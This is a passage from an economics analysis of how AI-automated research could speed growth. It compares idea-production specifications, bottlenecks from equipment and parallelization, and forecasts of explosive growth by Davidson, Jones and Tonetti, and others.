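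| Specification | M = 10 | M = 100 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-driven | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| Cobb-Douglas (ε = 1), goods share one-third | 4.6 times | 21.5 times | 100 times |
| Complements (ε = 0.75), goods share one-third | 3.8 times | 9.2 times | 15.6 times |
| Lab-equipment | No change | No change | No change |

The two mixed cases give similar results at M = 10, but at M = 1,000 the jump under Cobb-Douglas is more than six times as large as the jump with complements. With complements, the first tenfold increase in researchers multiplies the flow of ideas by 3.8, the second by 2.4 and the third by 1.7.

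The last row uses the textbook lab-equipment equation. In the 1991 version, R includes the laboratory's own labor with an exponent of 0.6. With the same machines, a tenfold increase in all research labor would then multiply the flow of ideas by 4, and a thousandfold increase would multiply it by 63, so Rivera-Batiz and Romer's equation behaves much like the Cobb-Douglas row.

### The ceiling when goods and labor are complements

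If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, ρ is negative, so S^ρ shrinks toward zero as the number of researchers grows. The labor term drops out of the research function, leaving

(γ·R^ρ)^(1/ρ) = γ^(1/ρ)·R

Since 1/ρ equals −ε/(1−ε), and R is still 1, the flow of ideas can never rise by more than a factor of

γ^(−ε/(1−ε))

With γ at one-third and ε at 0.75, the exponent is −3 and the ceiling is 27 times the old flow. Reaching half the ceiling, 13.5 times the old flow, takes about 460 times as many researchers, and reaching nine-tenths of it takes about 175,000 times as many. Long before that, adding research goods raises the flow more than adding researchers does. At M = 1,000, 1 percent more AI researchers raises the flow of ideas by 0.17 percent, while 1 percent more research goods raises it by 0.83 percent.

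Small changes in either parameter greatly alter the ceiling. The next table compares a goods share of one-third with one of 0.16, the low estimate from US business research costs.

| Elasticity (ε) | Ceiling, goods share 0.16 | Ceiling, goods share one-third |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 16 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 72 | 13 |
| 0.75 | 244 | 27 |
| 0.8 | 1,526 | 81 |

The preferred US estimates of ε lie between 0.7 and 0.8, and within that range the ceiling could be anywhere from 13 to about 1,500. A thousandfold fall in goods per researcher is also far outside the data behind those estimates, so the elasticity might change.

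### A permanent gain in the level of ideas

The jump in the flow does not last, because ideas get harder to find as A rises. In the labor-driven specification, growth returns to its old rate when S/A^β returns to its old value. If S is M times as large, A^β must also be M times as large, so A ends up higher by a factor of M^(1/β). With β = 1.86, ten times as many researchers eventually make A 3.4 times as high as it would otherwise have been.

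Suppose that A had been growing by 2.5 percent a year, supported by steady growth in research inputs that continues. When the AI researchers arrive, its growth rate jumps to 25 percent and then falls back toward 2.5 percent. After ten years, A is 2.2 times as high as it would have been without them. The ratio eventually approaches 3.4, which puts A permanently about 50 years ahead of its old path.

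In the Cobb-Douglas case, the initial jump is only 4.6 times. If laboratories keep spending the same share of output on goods, their purchases rise along with A, which adds to the gain. The condition for returning to the old growth rate is then

A^2.19 = 4.6 × A^0.33

where A is measured relative to its old path. The solution is 2.3, or 33 years' head start. If research goods never rose above their old path, A would be only 2.0 times as high. In the textbook lab-equipment model, A stays where it was.

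### A century of progress in a decade

The best-known forecasts assume that AI research effort keeps multiplying instead of jumping once. In its conservative scenario, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* supposes that AI matches human researchers when power constraints prevent training runs from growing further, and that AI's improvements to its own software are not self-reinforcing. Research effort still grows fivefold every year for a decade, or about ten-million-fold in total, because companies run more copies of the systems and make them more efficient.

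The forecast puts this effort into a labor-driven equation with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, measured in TFP. TFP rises about 50-fold in ten years, a gain that would take more than 300 years at its normal growth rate of 1.25 percent a year. A century of progress in a decade would require a much smaller increase in effort, roughly 600-fold.

This result depends more on the choice of specification than on any other assumption. The table uses the calibration from the earlier examples and assumes in all four cases that research labor grows fivefold each year while research goods stay on their old path.

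| Specification | Years of normal progress in a decade |
|---|---|
| Labor-driven | 280 |
| Cobb-Douglas, goods share one-third | 150 |
| Complements (ε = 0.75), goods share one-third | 48 |
| Lab-equipment | 10 |

With complements, an unlimited number of AI researchers from the first day would raise the progress made in a decade only from 48 to about 55 years' worth. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.8, it would be about 75 years' worth. In either case, making a century of progress in a decade would require more research goods or much better use of the existing ones.

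*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that equipment and experiments would hold research back, and models this with a Cobb-Douglas equation that gives thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs 0.3. Reaching ten times the normal growth rate then takes 3.7 times as much additional thinking as before, and sustaining it requires thinking to grow 43 percent faster. The forecast allows for such obstacles by raising the required growth in AI effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, still far below the projected ten-million-fold. But a Cobb-Douglas equation sets no ceiling on research output. If the inputs are complements, there is a ceiling, and allowing for more AI effort does not help once research is near it.

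The forecast also gives reasons why equipment may matter less than it appears to. Mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could advance fast enough to make average progress rapid even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. In experimental fields, AI researchers could reanalyze old data and replace some experiments with simulations. And if experiments were the scarce input, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing, designing and analyzing them.

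### When AI can do only some of the tasks

The discussion so far has assumed that AI researchers can do everything human researchers do. Benjamin Jones (2025) drops that assumption in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. (He is not the Charles Jones whose work on idea production appears in earlier sections.) He models research as many tasks, all of which people can do and some of which machines can do. The effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it can perform, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks between tasks are. Bottlenecks are strong when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low, and his main examples set it at 0.5.

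In these examples, machines of all kinds initially do half the tasks and receive a third of the budget. The research budget is fixed, but the laboratory can move money between tasks as prices and technology change. The table shows how much faster research could go if machines became infinitely productive at the tasks listed.

| Tasks at which machines become infinitely productive | Greatest possible speed-up |
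|---|---|
| Half of the work that machines already do | 1.44 times |
| All of the work that machines already do | 2.25 times |
| All of that, plus 25% of human tasks | 4 times |
| All of that, plus 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

A tenfold speed-up is impossible until machines take over about half of the human tasks, however good they are at the tasks they do. At 60 percent, they need to be about 100 times as productive as today's machines, and at 80 percent, about ten times. Extending AI to more tasks is therefore worth more than making it much better at a few.

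The figure of 225 rests on the generous assumption that microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators become infinitely productive along with AI. Jones notes that such large gains are harder to reach if AI does only part of the machines' work. If AI does all of the human tasks at no cost but the equipment stays as it is, his model allows a speed-up of only 9 times.

That is still three times the ceiling of 3 in the earlier table for the same elasticity and a goods share of one-third. The earlier ceiling holds the quantity of equipment fixed, but Jones's laboratory no longer pays for labor, so it can spend three times as much on equipment. At an elasticity of 0.75, the same shift in spending would raise the ceiling from 27 to 81. A single laboratory could make this shift quickly by buying equipment at the going price, but if every laboratory tried it at once, manufacturers would first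 have to build the equipment.

Partial automation also lowers the ceiling when equipment is fixed. Suppose that AI can do only half of researchers' work, measured by cost, and that the elasticity of substitution between all tasks is 0.75. The human work and goods that AI cannot replace then make up two-thirds of costs instead of one-third. The ceiling falls from 27 to 3.4, or to 4.7 if the displaced researchers all move to the remaining human tasks.

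Adding copies of an AI system therefore has a different effect from widening its range of skills. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes this distinction for AI research. Greater capability raises the ceiling on research by letting AI do more tasks, while greater efficiency supplies the automated labor that brings research closer to that ceiling.

As evidence of how strong the bottlenecks are in practice, Benjamin Jones cites a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor that covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found that collaborators were complements in every field, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.5 in the median field. This means that a strong colleague cannot easily make up for a weak one. The study did not examine equipment, so it is only indirect evidence about bottlenecks between researchers and their machines.

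He also points to past tools that vastly outperformed people. His computer takes a minute to run a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly that fast. This suggests strong bottlenecks, but economics may also have become harder over the same period, in which case computers helped more than the steady pace of progress implies.

The same logic applies when discoveries from different fields combine to raise the economy's productivity. If people cannot easily replace medical care or housing with better software, the fields that advance slowly have the most influence on overall growth. Jones calls this a double bottleneck. It weakens the argument that rapid progress in mathematics and computing could make the whole economy grow rapidly, though a smaller acceleration would still matter. If growth were 2.6 percent a year instead of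 1.8, people in 150 years would be about 50 times richer than today.

### Finding candidates and testing them

AI is better at some stages of research than at others. In a talk published as the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Benjamin Jones compared research to walking down an endless hallway of closed doors, most of which lead to broom closets. AI can cheaply suggest which doors to open. Google DeepMind's GNoME system, for example, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as people knew of before. But choosing a door is often the beginning of a project, and somebody still has to make the material and find a use for it.

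Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, write this division as an equation. Their model has four stages: finding a question, forming an idea, generating a specific design, and testing it. Research productivity is the product of the four stages' productivities, so doubling any one of them doubles research output. Their main example is the search for a small molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein. There are far too many possible molecules to test them all, so an AI model trained on earlier results picks the candidates.

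The productivity of the design stage is the probability that a chosen candidate works. If the probability is 1 in 50, a team needs 50 tests on average to find a working molecule. If a better model raises it to 1 in 10, the team needs 10 tests on average and makes five times as many discoveries with the same equipment.

Better choices can multiply output only up to a limit, because the probability that a candidate works cannot exceed 1. Once every candidate works, only more tests can produce more discoveries. In the example, perfect choices would multiply the laboratory's output by 50. How much AI can gain from better search therefore depends on how many of today's tests fail and how many of those failures anyone could have predicted.

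Researchers at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to look for porous materials that could capture carbon dioxide from air. Critics questioned whether the proposed materials would bind carbon dioxide well enough. One of the project's scientists replied that the aim had been to try out methods and find new questions, not to identify materials conclusively. Candidates like these have to be tested before they can count as discoveries.

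Agrawal and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Cavalli, which found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after the release of AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The laboratories needed people to check and interpret the predictions. Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgment to remain essential in science for about another decade. Testing would still limit research if they were wrong, because even a perfect AI scientist would have to wait for an assay to run.

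### Does better use of equipment count as more equipment?

If AI gets five times as many discoveries from the same laboratory, one could say that research goods are unchanged or that effective research goods have risen fivefold. The choice matters because every ceiling above assumes a fixed R.

The research function already includes part of the gain from better experiments. When a laboratory hires more people without buying more instruments, the extra people plan experiments more carefully, keep the instruments running at night and analyze the results in more depth. Labor substitutes for equipment in these ways, and the elasticity measures how easily it does so. Adding a separate bonus for well-planned experiments would count this part of the gain twice. The estimate of 48 years already includes as much improvement as an elasticity of 0.75 allows, so the argument that abundant thought would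 improve experiments does not by itself refute it.

AI may also do things that no number of additional people could have done with the same equipment. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, far more than a larger staff could have determined with the same X-ray machines. For many purposes, a prediction replaces an experiment, so AlphaFold works like a large addition to the stock of instruments. Some experiments are still needed, because AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but not the details of how other molecules attach to it.

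A multiplier q on research goods can represent this second kind of gain. If q is 3, one set of instruments is as productive as three, and the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.75 rises from 27 to 81. With 1,000 times as many researchers, the flow of ideas increases by a factor of 38 instead of 15.6. The flow triples even in the textbook lab-equipment model, where additional researchers have no effect.

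Growiec and his co-authors allow for such gains from computers and the internet in their estimates. They find a downward long-run trend for research capital, so improvements in the use of equipment have not always outpaced the growing difficulty of experiments.

Measuring q for AI would require comparing laboratories that have the same instruments and staff but differ in whether they use AI to select experiments. The gain from AI would probably be large where most tests fail for predictable reasons and there are good data to train a model on, and small where experiments are already well chosen or the only way to learn the result is to wait for it.

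### Limits to working in parallel

Researchers also have to wait for results, and more equipment may not shorten the wait. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find, install and test improvements, and each round depends on the results of the previous one.

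Growth models usually represent crowding by setting λ below 1. At λ = 0.75, a thousandfold increase in researchers raises the flow of ideas by a factor of only 178 in the labor-driven specification, but enough researchers can still produce any rate of progress. Trammell argues that there is instead a maximum amount of research effort that an economy can use productively at any moment. "Parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results, sets this maximum. Effective research input equals the raw input or this maximum, whichever is smaller.

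If today's methods can absorb at most 20 times the present research effort, 100 times as many researchers would raise the labor-driven flow of ideas 20-fold instead of 100-fold. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.75 between researchers and equipment, this limit has no effect at first, because the shortage of equipment already holds the increase to 9.2-fold. If laboratories also had ten times as much equipment, the research input would rise to 38 times its old level, but the flow of ideas would stop at 20 times. A shortage of equipment and a limit on parallel work can therefore be indistinguishable until laboratories get more equipment.

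Trammell describes two sources of the limit in AI research. First, some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each experiment. Second, researchers have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. This should be easier for AI systems than for people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share everything they produce. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time gain from this.

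The long-run effect depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the supply of researchers, the standard forecasts hold. If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than the supply of researchers, growth can still become explosive, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

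*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a milder version of this objection, credited to Trammell, in which the growth rate of TFP rises with the logarithm of research effort. Each tenfold increase in researchers adds 2.6 percentage points, so a ten-million-fold increase raises TFP growth from 1.5 to 19.6 percent a year. That is still 13 times the old rate, but the calculation leaves out the fact that ideas get harder to find. The paper acknowledges that once this effect is included, the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

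Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers and other inputs has usually held technology back more than any difficulty in using them at once, so past data would rarely show where the limit lies. He proposes giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit can rise.

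## What changes when AI research labor is bought with output

An AI researcher is a program that runs on chips, so its labor can be bought by paying for chips and electricity. If these cost $20,000 a year for each AI researcher, an annual budget of $1 billion pays for 50,000 of them, and a budget twice as large pays for 100,000. Extra money does not buy human researchers as easily because some of it only raises their pay, as Goolsbee found.

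Once AI can do a researcher's work, output can buy research labor, just as it buys microscopes and chemicals. Ideas raise output, and the extra output pays for more AI researchers and equipment. An economy whose research depends on labor then gains the economic feedback loop of the lab-equipment specification.

### When machines take over research tasks

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 book chapter, model research as many tasks, some of which machines do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. To keep the model simple, they assume that making goods takes only labor and ideas, so Y = A·L. In the notation used here, their idea production function is

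Ȧ = A^(1−β)·F(b·K, c·S)

K is the stock of machines in research, S is the number of researchers, and F is the formula for complements. The terms b and c depend on the share of tasks that machines do. When machines take over more tasks, c rises because the same researchers concentrate on fewer tasks.

If automation then stops, machines still become more plentiful as the economy grows, so the number of people eventually limits research. The equation approaches Ȧ = A^(1−β)·c·S, which is the labor-driven equation with a larger constant. One round of automation therefore permanently raises the level of A but leaves its long-run growth rate at n/β.

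If machines instead take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks every year, c keeps growing, at a rate of x/(1−ε), and

g_A = (x/(1−ε) + n)/β

With a β of 1.86, an elasticity of 0.5 and a workforce that grows by 1 percent a year, A grows by 0.54 percent a year in the long run without automation. If machines take over 0.5 percent of the remaining tasks each year, that rate doubles to 1.08 percent. Much faster automation adds little, because machines then become the scarce input. Growth cannot exceed 1.16 percent a year, which is also the rate when machines do every task.

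With every task automated, researchers drop out of the equation:

Ȧ = K·A^(1−β)

Machines come from investment. If investment is a constant share of output, K grows in the long run at the same rate as output, g_A + n. Steady growth of ideas then requires β·g_A = g_A + n, so

g_A = n/(β − 1)

This is the lab-equipment growth formula with λ at 1, although the model began with researchers as an essential input.

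Under full automation, growth explodes if β is below 1. If the elasticity between tasks is 1 rather than less than 1, partial automation can be enough. With A measured as labor-augmenting productivity, the chapter's condition is then that the automated share of research exceeds β. The last step of the published proof was wrong, but the condition still holds. Charles Jones's annotated copy credits Trammell with finding the mistake and supplying a correct proof.

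At a β of 1.86, even full automation of research falls well short of this condition. That value comes from human research and might differ for AI. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons why ideas get harder to find. First, each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything, which may matter much less to an AI system that can absorb far more of what is known. Second, the easy discoveries have already been made, which would hold AI back too. For growth to explode through the economic feedback loop alone, AI would have to cut β to just over half its historical value.

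### The same history, before and after

How much the new feedback loop adds depends on how much of it already existed. Three economies with the same history of ideas illustrate this. In the first, research used only researchers. In the second, goods made up a third of research inputs, with an elasticity of 1. The third followed the textbook lab-equipment equation. In all three, AI now takes over all research labor, while people still do all the work of producing goods. The workforce grows by 1 percent a year, research takes a constant share of output, and the cost of running an AI researcher stays constant relative to the price of other goods.

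| Research before automation | β that fits the history | Long-run growth of A before | Long-run growth of A after | Growth after ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-driven | 1.86 | 0.54% | 1.16% | 2.2 |
| Mixed, goods share one-third | 2.19 | 0.54% | 0.84% | 1.6 |
| Lab-equipment | 2.86 | 0.54% | 0.54% | 1.0 |

After automation, the formula n/(β − 1) applies to all three economies, but with different values of β. Automation adds no new feedback to the lab-equipment economy, because rising output was already paying for more research there and the higher β reflects this. In the labor-driven economy, all of the feedback from output to research starts with automation.

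Using the labor-driven β for an economy that already relied on research goods would count the same feedback twice. With a goods share of one-third, predicted growth would rise by a factor of 2.2 instead of 1.6.

Growth takes many decades to reach these long-run rates. Suppose A is growing by 2.5 percent a year when AI replaces human researchers, and the replacement causes no immediate jump in research. Without automation, A would rise 3.3-fold over the next century in all three economies. With automation, A rises 6.0-fold if research was labor-driven, 4.6-fold in the mixed case, and 3.3-fold in the lab-equipment case. Growth slows in every case because research inputs no longer grow as fast as they did.

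If goods and research labor are complements, the feedback matters somewhat more. Before automation, the slow growth of the human workforce would eventually have limited idea growth in the mixed case to 0.46 percent. After automation, output buys both inputs, so they can grow together. Growth is again 0.84 percent, now 1.8 times the rate before automation. The ceilings that apply when laboratories keep a fixed stock of equipment also rise, but only as fast as the economy can pay for more equipment.

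### Feedback between fields of research

The analysis so far has assumed that the cost of running an AI researcher stays constant relative to other prices. In practice, better chips and software make AI labor cheaper, and AI can help design both. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add this effect. Their model has several research sectors, and progress in one can make research in the others more productive. They call this the technological feedback loop, to distinguish it from the economic feedback loop, which runs through output.

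The supply of AI labor depends on what one might call effective computing, which is spending on chips, times the performance that a dollar buys, times the efficiency of the software. Let f be the share of the work in a sector that AI does. With a constant workforce, λ at 1 and an elasticity of substitution of 1 between human and AI work, growth explodes if

f_software/β_software + f_hardware/β_hardware + f_general/β_general + f_production > 1

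Each term shows how much additional effective computing eventually results, through one sector, from a 1 percent increase in it:

- **Software research.** A 1 percent increase in effective computing raises the input to software research by f percent. Since ideas get harder to find, this eventually improves software by f/β percent, and effective computing rises by the same percentage.
- **Hardware research.** The same steps lead to chips that do more computing per dollar.
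- **General research.** More AI labor raises the economy's overall stock of ideas by f/β percent. Output rises by the same percentage once capital has adjusted, and so does the money available for chips.
- **Production of goods.** AI labor raises output directly, which also pays for more chips.

Every increase in effective computing eventually causes a larger one if the terms add up to more than 1, and a smaller one if they add up to less than 1, in which case growth settles down.

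Davidson and colleagues set β at 3.1 for the whole economy, 0.2 for hardware and about 1 for software. The economy-wide value applies to TFP and is equivalent to 1.86 for labor-augmenting A. The terms are then f/1 for software research, f/0.2 for hardware research, f/1.86 for general research and f for production.

Hardware contributes most because its β is so low. A 1 percent increase in hardware research eventually improves chips by 5 percent, while a 1 percent increase in general research raises A by only about half a percent. Automating hardware research alone leads to explosive growth if 5f is more than 1, that is, if AI does more than 20 percent of the work. If software research is automated to the same degree, the sum is 6f and the threshold falls to 17 percent. If AI does the same share of all research and of ordinary production, the sum is about 7.5f and the threshold is 13 percent.

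Automating only general research cannot cause an explosion under this calibration, because the term is 0.54 even when AI does all of that research. The feedback still multiplies growth by 1/(1 − 0.54), or 2.2, as in the labor-driven economy in the table. The case for explosive growth therefore depends on chip and software research continuing to produce rapid progress, at close to its historical rate of return.

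### Which research input the estimates assume

The values of 3.1 and 0.2 match those of Bloom and colleagues, who measured research input by the effective number of researchers. That measure is right if labor drove past research. If research already used goods too, the thresholds need two corrections, because AI can take over only the part of research that people do, and β has to be higher to fit the same history.

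The correction to β is small for hardware because chips have improved much faster than real wages have grown. With a goods share of one-third, the hardware β rises from 0.20 to 0.22. Software has improved so quickly that its correction is negligible. For the economy as a whole, β rises by the full goods share, from 1.86 to 2.19.

The next table gives the share of human work that AI would have to take over for growth to explode, after both corrections. It assumes the goods are ordinary, so their supply grows with output. The goods shares are the low estimate from US business research costs and the one-third used in the other examples.

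| Where AI takes over human work | No research goods | Goods share 0.16 | Goods share one-third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware research | 20% | 25% | 33% |
| Hardware and software research | 17% | 21% | 27% |
| All research and production | 13% | 13% | 12% |

In the first two rows, research goods raise the threshold because AI in chip or software research does not increase the supply of ordinary instruments and materials. In the last row, AI in production increases that supply, which cancels the effect.

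For hardware research alone, the threshold is also 33 percent if the research goods are computers, which chip designers use heavily. Better chips would then make chip research more productive even without further automation. But they also did so in the past, so the β that fits the historical record is correspondingly higher.

A goods share in the data therefore makes explosive growth somewhat harder to reach if only AI research is automated, but does not rule it out. An error in β for hardware would matter more. If β were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the threshold for hardware research that uses no research goods would double to 40 percent.

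### A singularity within six years

The thresholds determine whether growth explodes, but not when. Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The simulation reaches a singularity, the point at which the equations give infinite output, within six years.

In the condition for explosive growth, fully automated software research contributes exactly 1 when β is 1, which is the threshold between steady and explosive growth. The extra 5 percent matters because it raises the total to 1.33, adding 0.25 through hardware research, 0.05 through production and 0.03 through general research.

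The result is more sensitive to β in software, and there is little evidence about its value. If this β were 1.5 instead of 1, software research would contribute only 0.67, and the total would fall to just below 1. Improvements in AI would still speed up research for a time, but growth would not explode.

Explosive growth in AI, through better chips and software, would also come years before comparable growth in income. If AI did 5 percent of the work in production, a thousandfold increase in effective computing would raise output by only 23 percent at first, and by about 70 percent after the capital stock and general research had fully adjusted.

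These calculations use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 1. If tasks are complements (an elasticity below 1), AI cannot produce an explosion by doing any fixed share of them below 100 percent. If AI does 20 percent of hardware research, the threshold in the simplest case, an unlimited supply of AI labor could make this research at most 1.95 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.75, and 1.25 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.5. The low thresholds therefore mark the start of an explosion only if human tasks do not become bottlenecks.

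### Weak links

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth can accelerate substantially only after automation has reached the vast majority of bottlenecks, which he calls weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, base a forecast on this argument.

If the elasticity of substitution between the tasks that make up production is 0.3, output has a ceiling like the one on research with fixed equipment, even if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1 percent. If AI became infinitely productive at half of all human work, which is about a third of the economy, output would rise by 18 percent. That gain would be 50 percent with an elasticity of 0.5 and 238 percent with an elasticity of 0.75.

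Automating a fixed set of tasks produces a one-time gain. To study growth over time, Jones and Tonetti use a lab-equipment model in which a constant share of output pays for research. New ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, so firms gradually shift tasks from people to machines. Because research uses the same goods as the rest of the economy, automating production automates research to the same degree.

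In the main scenario, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in US private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, income is 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth.

In the other scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, with a gap of 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

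The projections are still changing. In Jones and Tonetti's January draft, projected income in 2060 was 19 percent above its old trend instead of 13 percent. Bayesian Investor's July blog post, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), gives growth in the fastest scenario as 13 percent by 2040, compared with just under 10 percent in the March draft.

Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of all the feedback in their model with a number, Φ. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and otherwise settles at Φn/(1 − Φ). Φ is 2.06 in the computer scenario and 0.95 in the main one. Growth in the main scenario eventually reaches 19 percent a year, but this takes centuries.

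That eventual rate depends heavily on how hard ideas are to find. Jones and Tonetti set β at 3, citing an estimate by Bloom and colleagues, but that estimate uses effective researchers, while the model's research input is goods. With a β of 3, research spending in the model has to grow by 3 percent a year for the stock of ideas to grow by 1 percent. This fits a history in which research spending grew as fast as total output.

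Since 1955, however, US research spending has grown by slightly more than 4 percent a year after inflation. If that much spending growth was needed to produce the same growth in ideas, β would be about 4, and Φ would fall to 0.71. Long-run growth in the main scenario would then be 2.5 percent a year instead of 19 percent. In the computer scenario, Φ would still be about 1.5, so growth would explode even with the higher β.

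### How fast automation has to be

Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's own model supports this principle, since growth explodes in the computer scenario even with an elasticity of 0.3. The two sides disagree mainly about how quickly the remaining human tasks will be automated.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, when capital's share of income is stable, automating x percent of the remaining human tasks each year adds x/(1−ε) percentage points to growth, where ε is the elasticity. Their main scenario starts with an x of 1.7 percent, which adds 2.4 points, partly offset at first by declines in other productivity. Their computer scenario starts with an x of 4 percent. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume, and therefore expects the economy to grow by at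 least 30 percent a year by 2040. Growth of 30 percent would require automating about a fifth of the remaining tasks every year if the elasticity is 0.3, or about 7 percent if it is 0.75.

Automation at that steady pace gives fast but not explosive growth. For growth to keep accelerating, either the pace has to keep rising or machines have to eventually take over the last human task. In Jones and Tonetti's model the pace does rise, because automation produces more ideas, which lead to further automation. But in their main scenario, an economy that eventually automates everything and one in which people always do 3 percent of tasks grow at almost the same rate for the next 75 years.

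The two models also differ in where automation begins. Davidson and colleagues let AI take over software research long before most other work, and give chips and software their own low values of β. Jones and Tonetti use a single stock of ideas and automate research and production together, so their model cannot show what happens if AI research speeds up first. Their forecast therefore doesn't directly test the six-year simulation, but is more useful as a guide to how slowly rapid progress in a few fields might spread through the economy.

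Past automation gives only a rough idea of the pace to expect. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation rates by having ChatGPT list about 150 essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. They calculate that without the automation since 1950, US private business would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth. But if the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

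## What AI in ordinary production does for research

AI can also speed up research without doing any of it. If it helps farms, factories and offices produce more, part of the extra output can pay for instruments and materials. This extra spending greatly increases the flow of ideas in the lab-equipment specification but has no effect on it in the labor-driven one.

### A rise in output of 50 percent

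Suppose AI in ordinary production raises output by 50 percent at a given level of technology, once the capital stock has adjusted, while the number of researchers and their methods stay the same. If research keeps its share of output, laboratories buy 50 percent more goods.

In the textbook lab-equipment model, the flow of ideas rises by 50 percent. With a goods share of one-third and an elasticity of 1, it rises by a factor of 1.5^(1/3), or 14 percent. In the labor-driven specification it does not rise, because the larger research budgets only raise the pay of the same people.

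The economic feedback loop then adds to the gain. In the lab-equipment case, growth is back at its old rate when

A^2.86 = 1.5 × A

where A is measured relative to its old path. The solution is 1.24.

| Specification | Immediate rise in the flow of ideas | Eventual gain in A | Eventual gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-driven | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Mixed, goods share one-third | 14% | 8% | 61% |
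| Lab-equipment | 50% | 24% | 87% |

If A would otherwise have grown by 2.5 percent a year, the lab-equipment gain equals about nine years of that growth and the mixed gain about three. Both gains build up slowly. In the lab-equipment case, A is 10 percent above its old path after 10 years and 15 percent above after 20.

A sudden supply of AI researchers shows the opposite pattern, having the largest effect in the labor-driven case and none in the textbook lab-equipment model. The 1991 version of that model again falls in between, because its R includes the laboratory's own staff. If AI does not help those staff, 50 percent more machines raise the flow of ideas by 18 percent.

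For an increase of this size, it hardly matters whether goods and research labor are complements. But in the mixed case with an elasticity of 0.75, an unlimited supply of goods could raise the flow of ideas at most 3.4-fold.

The zero in the labor-driven row is based on the assumption that nobody changes jobs. US companies employ about 2 million people in research, just over 1 percent of the workforce. If AI displaced many workers and a small fraction of them could retrain as scientists, the number of researchers could rise by half. AI in production would then help research even if ideas came from people alone, though only after the new scientists had spent years in training.

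### Cheaper instruments

AI might also make research goods cheaper relative to everything else, for example by automating the factories that make microscopes. If the price of research goods falls by a third, the same budget buys 50 percent more of them. The effect on ideas is the same as in the table, but the economy does not get the initial 50 percent rise in output.

A price that keeps falling raises the long-run growth rate. If research goods get x percent cheaper each year relative to other goods, then with λ at 1 and an elasticity of 1,

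g_A = (n + γx)/(β − γ)

With the workforce growing by 1 percent a year and x at 2 percent, A grows by 1.6 percent a year in the lab-equipment case, 0.9 percent in the mixed case and 0.54 percent in the labor-driven case. These figures use values of β calculated assuming that research goods did not get cheaper in the past. If they had already been getting 2 percent cheaper each year, laboratories would have used more of them to produce the same ideas. The lab-equipment β would be 3.66 instead of 2.86, and A would grow by 1.1 percent a year instead of 1.6 percent.

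Official prices do not show how fast research goods are getting cheaper. The research price index in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026) rose from 100 in 2017 to 123.8 in 2025, or 2.7 percent a year. But the index covers researchers' pay as well as goods. If pay was two-thirds of costs and rose by 4 percent a year, the price of everything else barely changed.

The Kinect, a motion sensor that Microsoft released for its Xbox game console in November 2010, provides better evidence of what cheap instruments do. Hackers soon published software that let other devices use it, which gave engineers a cheap way to record movement in three dimensions. Before then, they had to write complex programs to extract this information from cameras.

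In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, Furman and Teodoridis (2020) found that the Kinect raised researchers' output and led them to work on more varied topics. The effect was larger for people who had never worked on motion sensing than for specialists. One researcher who had studied sound waves began using audio and video to detect seizures in infants. In an earlier study, *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, Teodoridis found that the cheaper technology partly replaced specialists in research teams.

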